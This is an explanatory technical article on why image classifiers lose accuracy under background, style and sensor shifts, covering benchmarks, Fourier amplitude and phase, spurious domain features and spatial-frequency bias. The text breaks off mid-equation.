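# Why image classifiers fail on new backgrounds, styles and sensors, and when frequency-space augmentation helps

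## What is a domain shift, and what are an image's amplitude and phase?

Domain shift is a change in the source of images between an image classifier's training and its use. An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that learns from examples that people have labeled to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. It often loses accuracy, sometimes a great deal, when the new pictures come from another camera, hospital or telescope, or when they are drawings and the training examples were photographs. The classes are the same, and a person would usually have little trouble with the new pictures. One explanation is that the network has come to depend on patterns of coarse and fine detail peculiar to its training images. In signal processing, the amplitude spectrum describes such patterns exactly, and several training methods work by altering it.

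### Domains and shifts

A domain is a source of images with its own look, such as one camera or one artistic style. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real deployments, model each domain $d$ as a fixed probability distribution $P_d$ over images and their labels. The training data then follow a mixture,

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d\, P_d,$$

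where $q_d$ is the share of training data from domain $d$, and the test data follow another mixture with different shares. An in-domain (ID) test uses fresh images from domains that had a share in training. An out-of-domain (OOD) test uses images from domains that contributed no labeled examples. The difference between the two scores is the usual estimate of what the shift costs.

Camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras ecologists leave in the wild, are the standard example of a background shift. Each camera is fixed in place, so its photographs all show nearly the same trees and ground, and a new camera's photographs show different ones. A style shift changes how things are depicted, as when a classifier that learned dogs and guitars from photographs has to recognize them in sketches. In a sensor shift, the instrument or its processing changes. For example, two telescopes record the same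 galaxy with different sharpness and through different color filters. Real cases do not always fit one category. Camera traps also differ in lighting, angle and which animals walk past, and this last difference is unrelated to how the pictures look.

Some features that vary between domains are useful for classification. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes robust domain-dependent features, which help to predict the class in every domain, from spurious ones, which are linked to the class only by accident in the training set. A camera-trap background contains both. Dry savanna makes an African elephant more likely at any camera, while a leafy Guatemalan forest makes one very unlikely. The exact number of trees behind the animal is not evidence of its species, but it will happen to correlate with some species if the training set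 covers few cameras. Removing backgrounds altogether would discard the savanna as well as the trees, and the classifier sometimes needs the savanna because the animal itself is often blurred or half hidden.

In domain generalization, training uses no data from the test domain, while in domain adaptation it may use that domain's images but not their labels. *WILDS* treats its camera-trap and tissue datasets, iWildCam and Camelyon17, as generalization problems. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also train without test-domain data in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, describe their setting as adaptation, with labeled images from some source domains and unlabeled images from the test domain. One common approach to adaptation, which *From Galaxy Zoo DECaLS to BASS/MzLS* (2024) describes for telescope surveys, is to align the network's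 internal representations of the two sets of images. The difference between the settings matters when comparing scores, because an adaptation method can learn about a new camera's background and colors from its unlabeled photographs, which a generalization method doesn't have during training.

### The test sets and their scores

A small group of datasets recurs throughout this research.

| Test set | What the classifier has to recognize | Domains | Usual score |
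|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 182 classes of animal, counting "empty" as one | 323 camera traps, 243 for training | macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | tumor or no tumor in a patch of tissue | 5 hospitals, 3 for training | accuracy |
| BirdCalls | bird species in a sound recording | microphones, 9 for training | macro F1 |
| Galaxy10 | shape of a galaxy | 2 telescope surveys | accuracy |
| PACS | 7 classes of object | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | accuracy |
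| Office-Home | 65 classes of object | art, clip art, product, real-world | accuracy |
| Digits-DG | the digits 0 to 9 | 4 older digit datasets | accuracy |
| CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C | 10 and 1,000 classes | 15 artificial corruptions, 5 strengths each | accuracy or error rate |

Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right. It misleads when a few classes dominate. About 34% of iWildCam's images are empty frames, so a program that answered "empty" every time would reach about 34% accuracy without recognizing a single animal. Macro F1 guards against this. For one class, precision is the fraction of the classifier's answers naming that class that are correct, and recall is the fraction of the class's images that the classifier finds. F1 combines them as

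$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes, so a species with a dozen photographs counts as much as the empty frames do. The program that always answers "empty" has an F1 of about 51% on that class and zero on the other 181, for a macro F1 of about 0.3%. Koh and colleagues prefer this score because rare and endangered species are often the ones that ecologists most need to monitor.

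For iWildCam, the ID test set contains photographs taken by the training cameras on other days, and the OOD test set contains 42,791 photographs from 48 cameras not used in training. Camelyon17 consists of 96-by-96-pixel image patches of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals. Most of the visible variation comes from differences in how the hospitals stain and scan their slides. Three hospitals supply the training patches, a fourth is used to choose among models, and the fifth provides the final test. Tumor and normal patches are equally common, so accuracy is a fair measure and guessing gives 50% accuracy. However, an OOD result on Camelyon17 covers only one hospital, which Koh and colleagues picked because its patches looked the most different.

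Two datasets share the name Galaxy10. Henry Leung and Jo Bovy of the University of Toronto built both from the votes of Galaxy Zoo volunteers, who sort galaxies by shape. The *Galaxy10 SDSS Dataset* page in the documentation for astroNN, an astronomy software package, describes 21,785 images of 69 by 69 pixels from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. astroNN's *Galaxy10 DECaLS Dataset* describes 17,736 images of 256 by 256 pixels from a newer survey with much better resolution. The datasets share only two of their three color filters, and their classes differ. Only the DECaLS set has a separate class for merging galaxies, and only the SDSS set has one for face-on disks without spiral arms. Anyone who trains on one survey and tests on the other must first decide which classes correspond, and two groups may decide differently. Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2023), in *DeepAstroUDA*, took nine of the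 DECaLS classes and used the same labels for their SDSS images. *Scaling Laws for Galaxy Images* (2024) also notes that the DECaLS set has duplicates, easily confused classes and no standard division into training and test images, which makes small differences between good models hard to interpret.

Researchers use leave-one-domain-out testing on PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG. They train on three of a dataset's four domains, test on the fourth, repeat this for each domain, and report the average. Xu and colleagues select the model using held-back images from the three training domains, so the test domain doesn't influence the choice. Of the three datasets, PACS has the widest differences in style, from photographs to bare line sketches. Office-Home's domains are more alike and differ partly in viewpoint. Digits-DG's domains differ in font, background and image quality.

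Gao and colleagues assembled BirdCalls from recordings of birdsong. They turned each clip into a mel-spectrogram, an image with time on the horizontal axis, pitch on the vertical axis and brightness showing loudness, so that an image classifier can treat it like any other picture. The domains are microphones, which differ in model, settings and location. For these images, "frequency" can mean the pitch of the sound, shown by height in the image, or the spatial frequency discussed below, which measures how quickly brightness varies across the image.

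CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are copies of the test images from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with added noise, blur, fog, compression and similar damage. They apply one type of damage at a time, which makes them convenient for controlled experiments. But Koh and colleagues caution that robustness to artificial damage may not carry over to the shifts in real deployments, citing a method that made models more robust on a standard dataset but less robust on satellite images. Results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a model will handle new cameras or hospitals.

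### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means altering the training images, usually at random and afresh each time the network processes them, while the test images stay as they are. Turning a photograph of a zebra left to right leaves it a photograph of a zebra, and the network gets an additional example at no cost in labeling. Flips, crops and rotations are generic augmentations, which people apply to any dataset without studying it. Four others appear again and again as points of comparison:

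- RandAugment picks a few operations at random from a fixed menu, such as rotation, shearing and changes of contrast, and applies them at a preset strength.
- MixUp takes a weighted average of two training images, pixel by pixel, and averages their labels with the same weights.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and weights the two labels by area.
- AugMix sends an image through several short random chains of simple operations, blends the results with the original, and penalizes the network when its predictions for the different versions disagree.

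Dataset-specific augmentations are designed by people who know how the domains of one dataset differ. For Camelyon17, one such augmentation varies the color of the tissue stains. Amplitude mixing is meant to work on any dataset. It blends the amplitude spectra of two images and keeps the phase of one, and it relies on a claim about what amplitude and phase contain.

### The Fourier transform of an image

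The discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. A wave, in this sense, is a pattern of evenly spaced light and dark bands that covers the whole picture, and its spatial frequency is the number of times the pattern repeats from one side to the other. Waves of low spatial frequency vary slowly and make up the broad areas, such as a sky that darkens toward the top. Waves of high spatial frequency vary within a few pixels and supply the fine detail: fur, film grain, the sharpness of an edge. Take a gray image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, both counted from 0, and write $x(m,n)$ for the brightness of the pixel in row $m$ and column $n$. The transform is a sum over all the pixels,

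$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m,\,n} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i\,(um/H \,+\, vn/W)},$$

which yields one complex number for each pair $(u,v)$, where $u$ is the wave's frequency down the image and $v$ its frequency across. With $R$ for the real part of that number and $I$ for the imaginary part, the amplitude and the phase are

$$A(u,v) = \sqrt{R^2 + I^2}, \qquad P(u,v) = \operatorname{atan2}(I, R).$$

Each wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase is an angle that sets where its light bands fall. The amplitudes together form the amplitude spectrum, and the phases form the phase spectrum. The inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly from these two spectra. A color image has a separate transform for each color channel. Researchers usually display an amplitude spectrum with the low frequencies in the middle, so a method that alters "the center of the spectrum" changes broad areas and leaves fine detail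 alone.

The row of four pixels [0, 4, 0, 0], black except for one bright pixel, gives a simple example of amplitude and phase. In one dimension the formula becomes $F(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{3} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i kn/4}$, for $k$ from 0 to 3. Only the pixel at $n = 1$ contributes, so $F(k) = 4e^{-i\pi k/2}$, which comes to 4, −4i, −4 and 4i. These four numbers all have amplitude 4 and differ only in phase.

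| Row of pixels | Amplitudes at k = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Phases at k = 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 0, 0, 0] | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° |
| [0, 4, 0, 0] | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0°, −90°, 180°, 90° |
| [0, 0, 4, 0] | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0°, 180°, 0°, 180° |
| [1, 1, 1, 1] | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0°, none, none, none |
| [2, 0, 2, 0] | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 0°, none, 0°, none |

The amplitude at $k = 0$ is the total brightness, which is the same for all five rows. An even gray row has zero amplitude at every other frequency. Stripes one pixel wide add the wave at $k = 2$, the highest frequency that four pixels can represent. The wave at $k = 3$ is the mirror image of the one at $k = 1$. A spike contains every frequency in equal strength, and moving it one pixel to the right subtracts $90° \times k$ from each phase but leaves the amplitudes unchanged. Shifting a whole photograph also changes only the phases, provided that pixels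 that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. If an animal moves in front of a fixed background, the amplitudes do change, because the animal's waves combine differently with those of the background.

Xu and colleagues, and later Wang and colleagues, give the phase as the arctangent of $I/R$, which can be wrong because the division loses the separate signs of $R$ and $I$. In the example, the spike in [0, 4, 0, 0] has $R = -4$ and $I = 0$ at $k = 2$, so its phase is 180°, but the formula gives 0°. The two-argument function atan2 keeps both signs and gives the correct angle.

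### Pictures from amplitude alone and from phase alone

If we keep the amplitudes of [0, 4, 0, 0] and set every phase to zero, the inverse transform returns [4, 0, 0, 0]. The result would be the same if the 4 had been in any other position. If we instead keep the phases and set every amplitude to 1, the inverse transform returns [0, 1, 0, 0], a dimmer spike in the original position.

Photographs behave similarly. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979), in *Phase in Speech and Pictures*, described the amplitude-only version of a photograph as a small bright region near the origin of a dark field, with no resemblance to the original. With all phases at zero, every wave has its crest at the same point, so the waves add up to a bright spot there. The phase-only version was recognizable and looked like a sketch of the scene's edges under a layer of noise. Photographs have much more amplitude at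 low frequencies than at high ones, so making all the amplitudes equal strengthens fine detail relative to broad areas and brings out lines and edges.

Two years later, Alan Oppenheim and Jae Lim of MIT reviewed this and related work in *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (1981). In the paper's best-known demonstration, they combined the phase of picture A with the amplitude of picture B, and the phase of B with the amplitude of A. Each hybrid most resembled the picture that had supplied its phase. They also combined the phase of one image with the average amplitude of five unrelated images, and the result looked somewhat more natural than the version with equal amplitudes. They traced the observation to crystallography, where Srinivasan had reported in 1961 that a map of a crystal calculated with the right phases and the wrong amplitudes still showed most of the atoms in their proper places.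 Their informal explanation is that phase holds the location of events such as lines and points, as it does for the spike, and that recognition depends largely on location.

The 1979 group blurred a photograph with a filter that changed its amplitudes but not its phases. When they discarded the amplitudes and rebuilt the picture from phase, they got the same image that the sharp photograph would have given. A symmetrical blur from a lens or telescope acts in much the same way, at least at the frequencies it weakens without reversing. So does a uniform change of contrast, which multiplies all the amplitudes by the same number. For sensor differences of this type, it is close to literally true that amplitude carries the look of the instrument and phase carries the content.

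The claim that phase matters more than amplitude is weaker as a general rule. These demonstrations tested whether a person could still recognize the scene. Oppenheim and Lim considered none of the theoretical justifications for the importance of phase conclusive, and one that they cite gives phase a moderate advantage, with phase needing 1.37 bits more than amplitude for equal distortion of a random signal. They also gave cases in which phase alone is not enough. The row [4, 1, 0, 1] has amplitudes 6, 4, 2, 4 and all its phases are zero, as are those of [4, 0, 0, 0]. Its phase-only version is [1, 0, 0, 0], which loses the two fainter pixels because only the amplitudes distinguished the two rows. Similarly, a sustained vowel is identified by a few peaks in its amplitude spectrum, and setting all the amplitudes equal removes them. Oppenheim and Lim concluded that a phase-only version stays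 intelligible when the amplitude spectrum is "sufficiently smooth", meaning that it lacks such peaks. An image whose class lies in a regular texture, such as a weave or stripes, does have these peaks.

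## Why does a classifier trained on a few domains fail on new ones?

A classifier that does well on its training domains can lose from one to more than forty points on a new one, depending on the type of shift, the network's pretraining and the details of the test. Part of the explanation is statistical and unrelated to spatial frequencies. A handful of cameras or hospitals differ from one another in many ways, and with so few of them, some of those differences correlate with the classes by chance.

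### Losses on new cameras, hospitals and telescopes

The scores below come from networks trained without any augmentation aimed at the domain shift. For their baseline, Wang and colleagues first trained only the final layer of a pretrained network, then all of its layers.

| Test set | Network | ID score | OOD score | Loss | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | ResNet-50 | 46.5 | 30.2 | 16.3 | Gao and colleagues |
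| iWildCam | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.6 | 43.5 | 12.1 | Gao and colleagues |
| Camelyon17 | DenseNet-121, from random weights | 89.3 | 65.2 | 24.1 | Gao and colleagues |
| Camelyon17 | DenseNet-121, pretrained | 92.3 | 91.4 | 0.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| Camelyon17 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 3.5 | Gao and colleagues |
| BirdCalls | EfficientNet-B0 | 70.0 | 27.8 | 42.2 | Gao and colleagues |
| Galaxy10 | ResNet-18 | 93.6 | 54.3 | 39.3 | Wang and colleagues |

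These results come from models of their time. ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNet are fairly small convolutional networks, which classify an image by combining local patterns in it. CLIP, a much larger model pretrained to match pictures with captions, started from a higher score on iWildCam but still lost 12 points on new cameras.

The Camelyon17 rows are somewhat suspect. One DenseNet lost 24 points at the new hospital, while another with the same architecture lost less than one. The obvious difference is the pretraining, although the two groups may have used other different settings too. So the often-quoted fall from 89.3% to 65.2% is partly a result of training from scratch on three hospitals, and it is a poor guide to what a pretrained network would lose. Some of the Galaxy10 loss may also come from the mismatched classes of the two surveys.

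A lower score on new domains can also mean that the new images are harder. Gao and colleagues checked this for BirdCalls by training a second classifier on 365 clips from the new microphones. It reached a macro F1 of 51.9 on other clips from those microphones, while the original classifier, trained on 2,089 clips, reached 23.9 on the same clips. The second classifier scored more than twice as high with less than a fifth of the data, so the change of microphones must account for most of the failure. The new clips may also be harder, since the original classifier scored 70.8 on its own microphones. By contrast, in *Mind the Gap* (2022), a study of tumor outlining across several scanners, every model did worst on a scanner that had supplied training images.

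In Wang and colleagues' leave-one-domain-out tests of style changes on PACS, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 97.6% of photographs, 84.9% of art paintings, 77.0% of cartoons and 76.8% of sketches. Without ID scores for comparison, we can't tell how much accuracy fell because of the change in style, and sketches may simply be harder to recognize. Pretraining probably also helped on photographs, since networks of this kind are usually pretrained on a large collection of them.

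### Changing the scanner

Pathology allows cleaner experiments on sensors because laboratories can change the scanner while keeping the tissue type and staining roughly constant. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) used 200 breast cancer cases and four scanners to study the detection of mitotic figures (dividing cells). Models trained on images from the test scanner had an average F1 of 0.683, compared with 0.325 for models trained on a single other scanner.

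Newer models do better, but the problem remains. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained on two scanners and tested on a third, using each of the three as the test scanner in turn. Their task was easier than Aubreville's because the program only had to classify cells that someone had already located. A ResNet-18 scored 0.711 on the unseen scanner. Four foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images and then adapted to the task, scored between 0.767 and 0.814.

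Their experiment also separates failures to recognize dividing cells from failures caused by a wrong cutoff. A classifier gives each cell a score and calls it mitotic if the score exceeds a cutoff. On a new scanner, all the scores may drift up or down together, so that the old cutoff is wrong even though the classifier still ranks dividing cells above the others. On one scanner, a small network that they had trained to imitate a foundation model called 21% of cells mitotic when the true share was 35%. Across the three scanners, moving the cutoff raised the average F1 of such a network from 0.725 to 0.762 without retraining it. Part of the apparent failure to recognize cells is therefore poor calibration, which is much easier to fix. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, which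 compared scans of the same slides from different devices. The ranking stayed largely stable while the predicted probabilities shifted.

Changing scanners reduces performance more in some types of medical imaging than in others. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports a loss in eleven of fourteen medical imaging settings, with the worst losses in MRI, moderate ones in X-ray and minimal ones in CT. It suggests that this is because MRI images depend more on settings that vary between scanners. Large models are still sensitive to such differences. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 pathology foundation models for their dependence on laboratory procedure and scanner hardware, and found robustness deficits in all 20.

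### Swapping the background

A new camera trap changes the background, the light and the animals at once. To isolate the effect of the background, researchers cut objects out of photographs and paste them onto other scenes. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) did this with ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish. One version placed each object on a background from another photograph of the same class, and a second used a background from a random class. Both versions have rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them measures how much it depends on a matching background.

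A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the objects on matching backgrounds and 76.3% of those on random ones. Of the 20 points lost between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, 14 were already lost on matching backgrounds, and only 6 appeared when the background's class changed. The gap between matching and random backgrounds was 8 to 14 points for the other pretrained networks and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes.

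Those figures are averages, and the worst cases are much worse. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class. Classifiers trained on images with the object removed still classified 40–50% of their test images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

Accuracy rose on every test as the group enlarged the training set from a quarter of its original size to four times that size, but the difference between matching and random backgrounds stayed almost the same. The difference was smaller for ImageNet-pretrained networks. The group took this as a sign that these networks depend less on backgrounds, but couldn't explain why. There is room for doubt, because the difference shrank mainly through the pretrained network doing worse on matching backgrounds. On random backgrounds, the pretrained ResNet-50 scored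 76.3% and the one trained on nine classes scored 75.6%.

Recent models also depend on the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds, ranging from scenes typical of a class similar to the object's to scenes typical of a very different class. Accuracy fell steadily with this distance in all 35 models, including CLIP, by 9 to 19 points across the scale. Given only the background, six representative models picked the right class out of a thousand 13.3% of the time on average. The distances came from the weights of ten trained classifiers, so the scale reflects what classifiers treat as similar. With distances from a dictionary of word meanings instead, the accuracy curve had a different shape.

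They also examined one vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and then combines the evidence from them. In some of its errors, the final answer was wrong even though many patches pointed to the correct object. Reweighting the patches recovered up to 5.7 points of accuracy on the images used to develop the method. So sometimes a network detects the object, but a misleading background outweighs it when the network combines the evidence.

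However, neither experiment measures how much accuracy a classifier would lose on images from a new camera. Insects are found on leaves and fish in water, so pasting a fish onto a random scene destroys an association that holds nearly everywhere. A new camera trap usually preserves such associations but changes incidental details of the background.

### Four kinds of feature

Besides robust and spurious domain features, Gao and colleagues identify two kinds of features that don't vary between domains: object features, which help predict the class, and noise, which doesn't.

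| Kind | Predicts the class everywhere? | Varies between domains? | Camera traps | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | yes | no | the animal | abnormal cells |
| Noise | no | no | which way the animal faces | which way up the patch is |
| Robust domain | yes | yes | habitat | cell features linked to cancer stage |
| Spurious domain | no | yes | exact layout of trees and rocks | stain color |

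The tissue column shows why the two domain features need different treatment. In Camelyon17, most patients at two of the training hospitals had an earlier stage of breast cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had a later one. Stage affects how tumor cells look, so a classifier should use this difference between hospitals. The hospitals also differ in stain color, which is unrelated to cancer. Yet tumor and normal tissue had different average colors in the training patches, so a classifier could separate many of them with a simple color threshold. Balancing the classes within each hospital didn't prevent this.

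These categories describe the whole population of possible domains. Stain color is independent of the diagnosis across all hospitals taken together, but the two can still be correlated in the three hospitals that supplied the training data.

### Why more images from the same cameras don't help

In a simple example, two camera traps supply all the training images. Camera A stands in savanna with a fallen log in view, and camera B stands in forest with no log. The habitat feature is +1 for savanna and −1 for forest, and the log feature is +1 if a log is present and −1 if not. The target equals the true habitat value, regardless of the log. Each photograph measures both features with random errors of variance 0.1.

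At these two cameras, the log predicts savanna as well as the savanna's own appearance does. The best predictor uses both, because the average of two blurred readings is more accurate than either one. The results below come from linear regression on unlimited photographs. The error is the mean squared error, and the "new cameras" have every combination of log and habitat equally often.

| Training | Weight on habitat | Weight on log | Error, training cameras | Error, new cameras |
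|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras A and B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| A, B and a third in savanna without a log | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Habitat alone | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Using the log nearly halves the error on the training cameras but makes the error on new cameras six times as large. Another million photographs from A and B would leave the first row unchanged, because the log would still be present in the savanna and absent from the forest, whereas adding one more camera breaks the association. Gao and colleagues call this the finite-domain effect. With few domains, spurious features correlate with robust ones by accident, and only new domains can show that the correlation is accidental. This is also why the problem doesn't show up in the ID score.

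Real backgrounds have many more features than two, and the general model allows for this. Each domain $d$ has a list of robust attributes $\mu_{\text{robust}}$ and a list of spurious attributes $\mu_{\text{spu}}$, drawn at random from normal distributions with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. An image from that domain contains noisy copies of both lists, in which every entry has an added error of variance $\sigma^2$. The ratio $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ is large when images from one domain resemble each other much more than they resemble images from elsewhere, as with a fixed camera. The quantity to predict is

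$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}} \cdot x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{robust}} \cdot \mu_{\text{robust}} + \text{noise},$$

where $x_{\text{obj}}$ contains the object features and the $\beta$ terms are fixed weights. Spurious attributes don't appear in it, so the right weight for them is zero.

### A lower limit on the error

Theorem 1 gives the least that ordinary training must lose in this model. Let $D$ be the number of training domains and $p_{\text{dom}}$ the number of robust and spurious attributes together. If $D < p_{\text{dom}}$, then the expected OOD error exceeds that of the best possible linear predictor by at least

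$$\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\,\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right),$$

where $\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared robust weights. The number of images doesn't appear in the formula, because the theorem already assumes infinitely many per domain.

The proof follows the two-camera example. Picture each domain as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. $D$ points can vary in at most $D$ independent directions, which leaves at least $p_{\text{dom}} - D$ directions in which the training domains don't vary at all. Regression has nothing to learn from in those directions and gives them zero weight. In the example, the missing direction was "savanna without a log, or forest with one". Each missing direction $u$ costs

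$$\frac{\tau^4}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(u\cdot\beta)^2,$$

where $\beta$ lists the true weights of all the domain attributes, with zeros for the spurious ones. Because the domains are random and no direction is special, each direction carries on average an equal share, $\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2/p_{\text{dom}}$, of the total squared weight. Multiplying the cost by the number of missing directions gives the bound. The proof ignores errors in the other $D$ directions, so the true loss is usually larger.

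Even the best linear predictor makes some error, since it works from noisy copies of the robust attributes. That part of its error is $\tau^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2/(1+\gamma^2)$. Dividing the bound by it leaves a simple multiple,

$$\gamma^2\left(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right).$$

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues set $\gamma^2 = 10$ and used 5 robust and 500 spurious attributes, so $p_{\text{dom}} = 505$. With 243 domains, the number of training cameras in iWildCam, the excess error is at least $10 \times (1 - 243/505)$, or about 5.2, times the irreducible error due to feature noise. With 9 domains, as in BirdCalls, it is at least 9.8 times as large, and with 400 it is at least 2.1 times as large. In the simulations, which used 100,000 examples in total, the OOD error also fell only slowly as the number of domains grew.

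These multiples illustrate the formula and don't predict the loss on any real dataset. Nobody has counted the attributes that distinguish one camera trap from another, and if $p_{\text{dom}}$ were 5,000, the 243 cameras would hardly reduce the bound. The theorem also assumes that the attributes arrive as separate numbers, that the answer is a linear function of them, and that training and test domains come from the same population. The last assumption is optimistic for Camelyon17, whose test hospital was deliberately chosen to be unusual. The other two are simplifications, because a deep network has to extract its features from pixels, and pretraining may already have taught it which ones to ignore. That would be consistent with the pretrained DenseNet losing less than one point with only three training hospitals, which we wouldn't expect from the theorem alone.

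In the model, we can avoid this failure by collecting more domains or by reducing the number of attributes the classifier can use. Randomizing the spurious attributes during training does the latter, and would leave 5 dimensions instead of 505 to learn from 243 cameras. But this requires knowing which attributes are spurious. The model also treats all 500 spurious attributes alike, whereas a real network may learn some, including particular spatial frequencies, much more readily than others.

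## Which spatial frequencies do image classifiers learn to rely on?

Image classifiers can learn to use almost any band of spatial frequencies, including fine detail that people can barely see. The training images largely determine which bands a network uses. Low frequencies often have an advantage because photographs contain much more of them, but networks also learn high frequencies when these separate the classes well.

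### Classifying from coarse or fine detail alone

A low-pass filter keeps an image's low spatial frequencies and removes the high ones, which blurs it. A high-pass filter does the reverse and leaves faint outlines and grain. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on ImageNet photographs passed through one of these filters, then tested them on photographs filtered the same way. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy. With heavy low-pass filtering, the images looked like blobs of color, but accuracy was still above 30%. With heavy high-pass filtering, accuracy was about 50%, on images so faint that the researchers had to rescale them to make anything visible to readers.

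Both bands therefore contain plenty of information about the class. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on images like the training images, so it doesn't discourage a network from using the fine detail. But each network in this experiment was trained on only one band. The results show which information is available in a photograph, and a network trained on whole photographs might use only some of it.

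Haohan Wang, Xindi Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied networks trained on whole images. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, and split each photograph into a low-frequency part, containing the frequencies within radius $r$ of the center of the spectrum, and a high-frequency part, containing the rest. They show eight test images that an ordinary ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high-frequency part alone but wrongly from the low-frequency part, even though the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original to a person. These examples were selected, so they show that this happens but not how often.

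The group also trained networks on one part only and tested them on whole images:

| Radius $r$ | Accuracy after training on the low part | Accuracy after training on the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing gives 10%, and Haohan Wang and colleagues' ordinary network scored 85.6%. They concluded that what a network learns from low frequencies generalizes much better than what it learns from high ones. The right-hand column need not contradict the 50% that Yin and colleagues got from high frequencies, because the tests were different. Yin's group filtered the test images too, whereas here a network trained only on high frequencies was tested on images that also contained low ones. The low frequencies have much larger amplitudes and probably swamped the detail that the network had learned to use, so the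 column is poor evidence that high frequencies are uninformative.

The group's measurements during training are more useful. After one pass through the training images, the ordinary network could classify about 40% of them from their low-frequency part at radius 4. When the group shuffled the labels so that the network could only memorize them, it learned almost nothing from that part. So the network's early preference for low frequencies depended on their connection with the labels.

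In a further test, they gave filtered photographs to an object detector trained on unfiltered ones. Its average precision fell from 35.6% to 27.5% when only the low frequencies remained, and to 10.7% when only the high frequencies remained. The detector evidently used both, but losing the high frequencies hurt its performance much less than losing the low ones. Yet in 1,684 of the 5,000 images, it recognized some objects better after the high frequencies were removed.

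### Spatial frequency and function frequency

Theorems show that, under various simplifying conditions, a neural network fits slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias or the frequency principle. These theorems concern function frequency, which is how rapidly the network's output varies as its input changes. Because spatial frequency is instead a property of the image, they don't directly explain why a classifier would learn low spatial frequencies first.

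Two tiny programs that classify a row of four pixels show the difference between spatial frequency and function frequency. A stripe detector computes $x_0 - x_1 + x_2 - x_3$, which is the Fourier transform at $k = 2$, the frequency of one-pixel stripes. It gives 0 for the uniform gray row [1, 1, 1, 1] and 4 for the striped row [2, 0, 2, 0]. Its output rises in proportion to the contrast of the stripes, so its function frequency is very low. A brightness counter adds up the four pixels, rounds the total, and outputs "cat" if it is even and "dog" if it is odd. It uses only the average brightness, which has a spatial frequency of zero, but its output flips repeatedly as the row gets brighter, so its function frequency is high.

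Spectral bias would make a network learn the stripe detector before the counter, even though the stripe detector uses the highest spatial frequency and the counter uses the lowest. In *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) warn that researchers widely confuse the two meanings of frequency. For example, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites the main spectral bias paper, by Rahaman and colleagues, for the claim that networks learn to use low spatial frequencies before high ones. This claim is often true, as the CIFAR-10 experiment found, but it needs a different explanation.

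### How the training images select frequencies

Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) offer one explanation in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*. A convolutional network slides a grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. This multiplies each wave in the image by the value of the kernel's Fourier transform at that wave's frequency. If that value is close to zero, almost none of the wave reaches the later layers.

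The theory covers a very simple network, with one kernel as large as the image followed by one layer of weights. It starts from the average image of each class. A standard decomposition (the singular value decomposition) turns these averages into a series of patterns, from the broadest distinction between classes to the finest. For one such pattern, in the form that He and colleagues give and with simpler symbols, the kernel changes during training as

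$$\frac{dp_j}{dt} = c\,p_j\,w_j\,(s-a).$$

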